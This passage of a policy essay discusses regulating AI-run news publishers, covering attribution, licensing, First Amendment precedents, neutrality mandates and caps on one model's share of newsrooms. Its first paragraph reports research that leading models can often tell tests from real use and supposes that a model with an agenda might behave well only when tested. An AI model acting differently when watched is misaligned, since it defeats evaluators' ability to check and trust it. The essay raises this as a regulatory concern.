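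Newspapers and broadcasts are also public. Stanley Baldwin could attack the *Daily Mail* because everyone knew what it had printed. A chatbot can give each user a different answer that nobody else sees. Researchers can set up test accounts or ask volunteers to donate their conversations. But Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from real use, so a model with an agenda might behave well only during tests.

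Publishers used to need things that governments controlled, such as broadcasting frequencies. An AI publisher can rent a computer in another country and, if a regulator closes one of its sites, open others. This makes licences much weaker, but also makes it harder for a government like Putin's to silence critics. Reaching a large audience still depends on a few search engines, app stores and popular assistants, so limits are more likely to work there.

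It may be impossible to tell whether an AI system is acting for itself or for somebody else. A slant could come from the owner, an employee like the one xAI blamed, a customer's instructions, a hacker or the model's own training. A rule that applied only to people would miss a model acting on its own, but people would have a reason to blame the machine if the rule covered only autonomous AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". California's approach to liability avoids some of this problem by holding companies to the same standard whether or not the AI acted autonomously.

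### Free speech and competition

American courts would probably strike down some of these limits. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from politicians they had attacked. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) relies on this precedent to oppose New York's FAIR News Act. It also argues that the bill never defines "substantially" and that small newsrooms could avoid its fines of up to $5,000 per violation only by labelling everything or giving up AI. The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that liability would depend on the tools a station used, not on whether the story was true. A station could be liable for an agency report it didn't know AI had written.

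These are good objections to labelling every article, but they are weaker against disclosing who controls an outlet. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press makes a similar distinction in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. He says federal rules have long made media companies disclose their owners and investors, whereas the bill extends to editorial content. Naming the model supplier and operator once, on a publisher's ownership page, would be much closer to the established practice.

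Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI system's editorial choices. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a platform's decisions about which posts to show can be protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would still be true if a platform's owners handed those decisions to an AI. Even if the law protected AI-run outlets less, their human readers would still have an interest in reading what they publish.

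A government that enforces neutrality may also favour some views over others. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers purchases, not what companies may publish, but a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its model agree with the administration. Requiring companies to disclose information and give testers access is safer, because officials don't have to decide which answers are neutral.

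Limits on ownership are easier to defend in court than limits on content. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that freedom of the press did not exempt the Associated Press, a news agency, from competition law. Newspapers were using the agency's rules to deny its reports to their rivals. An AI developer that supplied most of a country's newsrooms could expect courts to rule the same way if it shut out competitors.

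The economic objection is that a cap on attention share by model would punish a company for making the best product. The cap might also force small newsrooms to use worse or more expensive models, and some would close. Regulators could respond by treating large suppliers as Britain treated the BBC and ITN. A developer above the threshold could keep its customers if each newsroom controlled its own instructions to the model, outside testers had proper access and customers could switch models quickly.

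A cap could easily do harm in places that already have little news. Suppose a town has one newspaper, written by people, and cheap AI allows two more to open. If all three then use the same model, that model has a 100% share, as the old newspaper did. Making it easy for the papers to change models might give the town a second source of news, whereas closing two of them would not.
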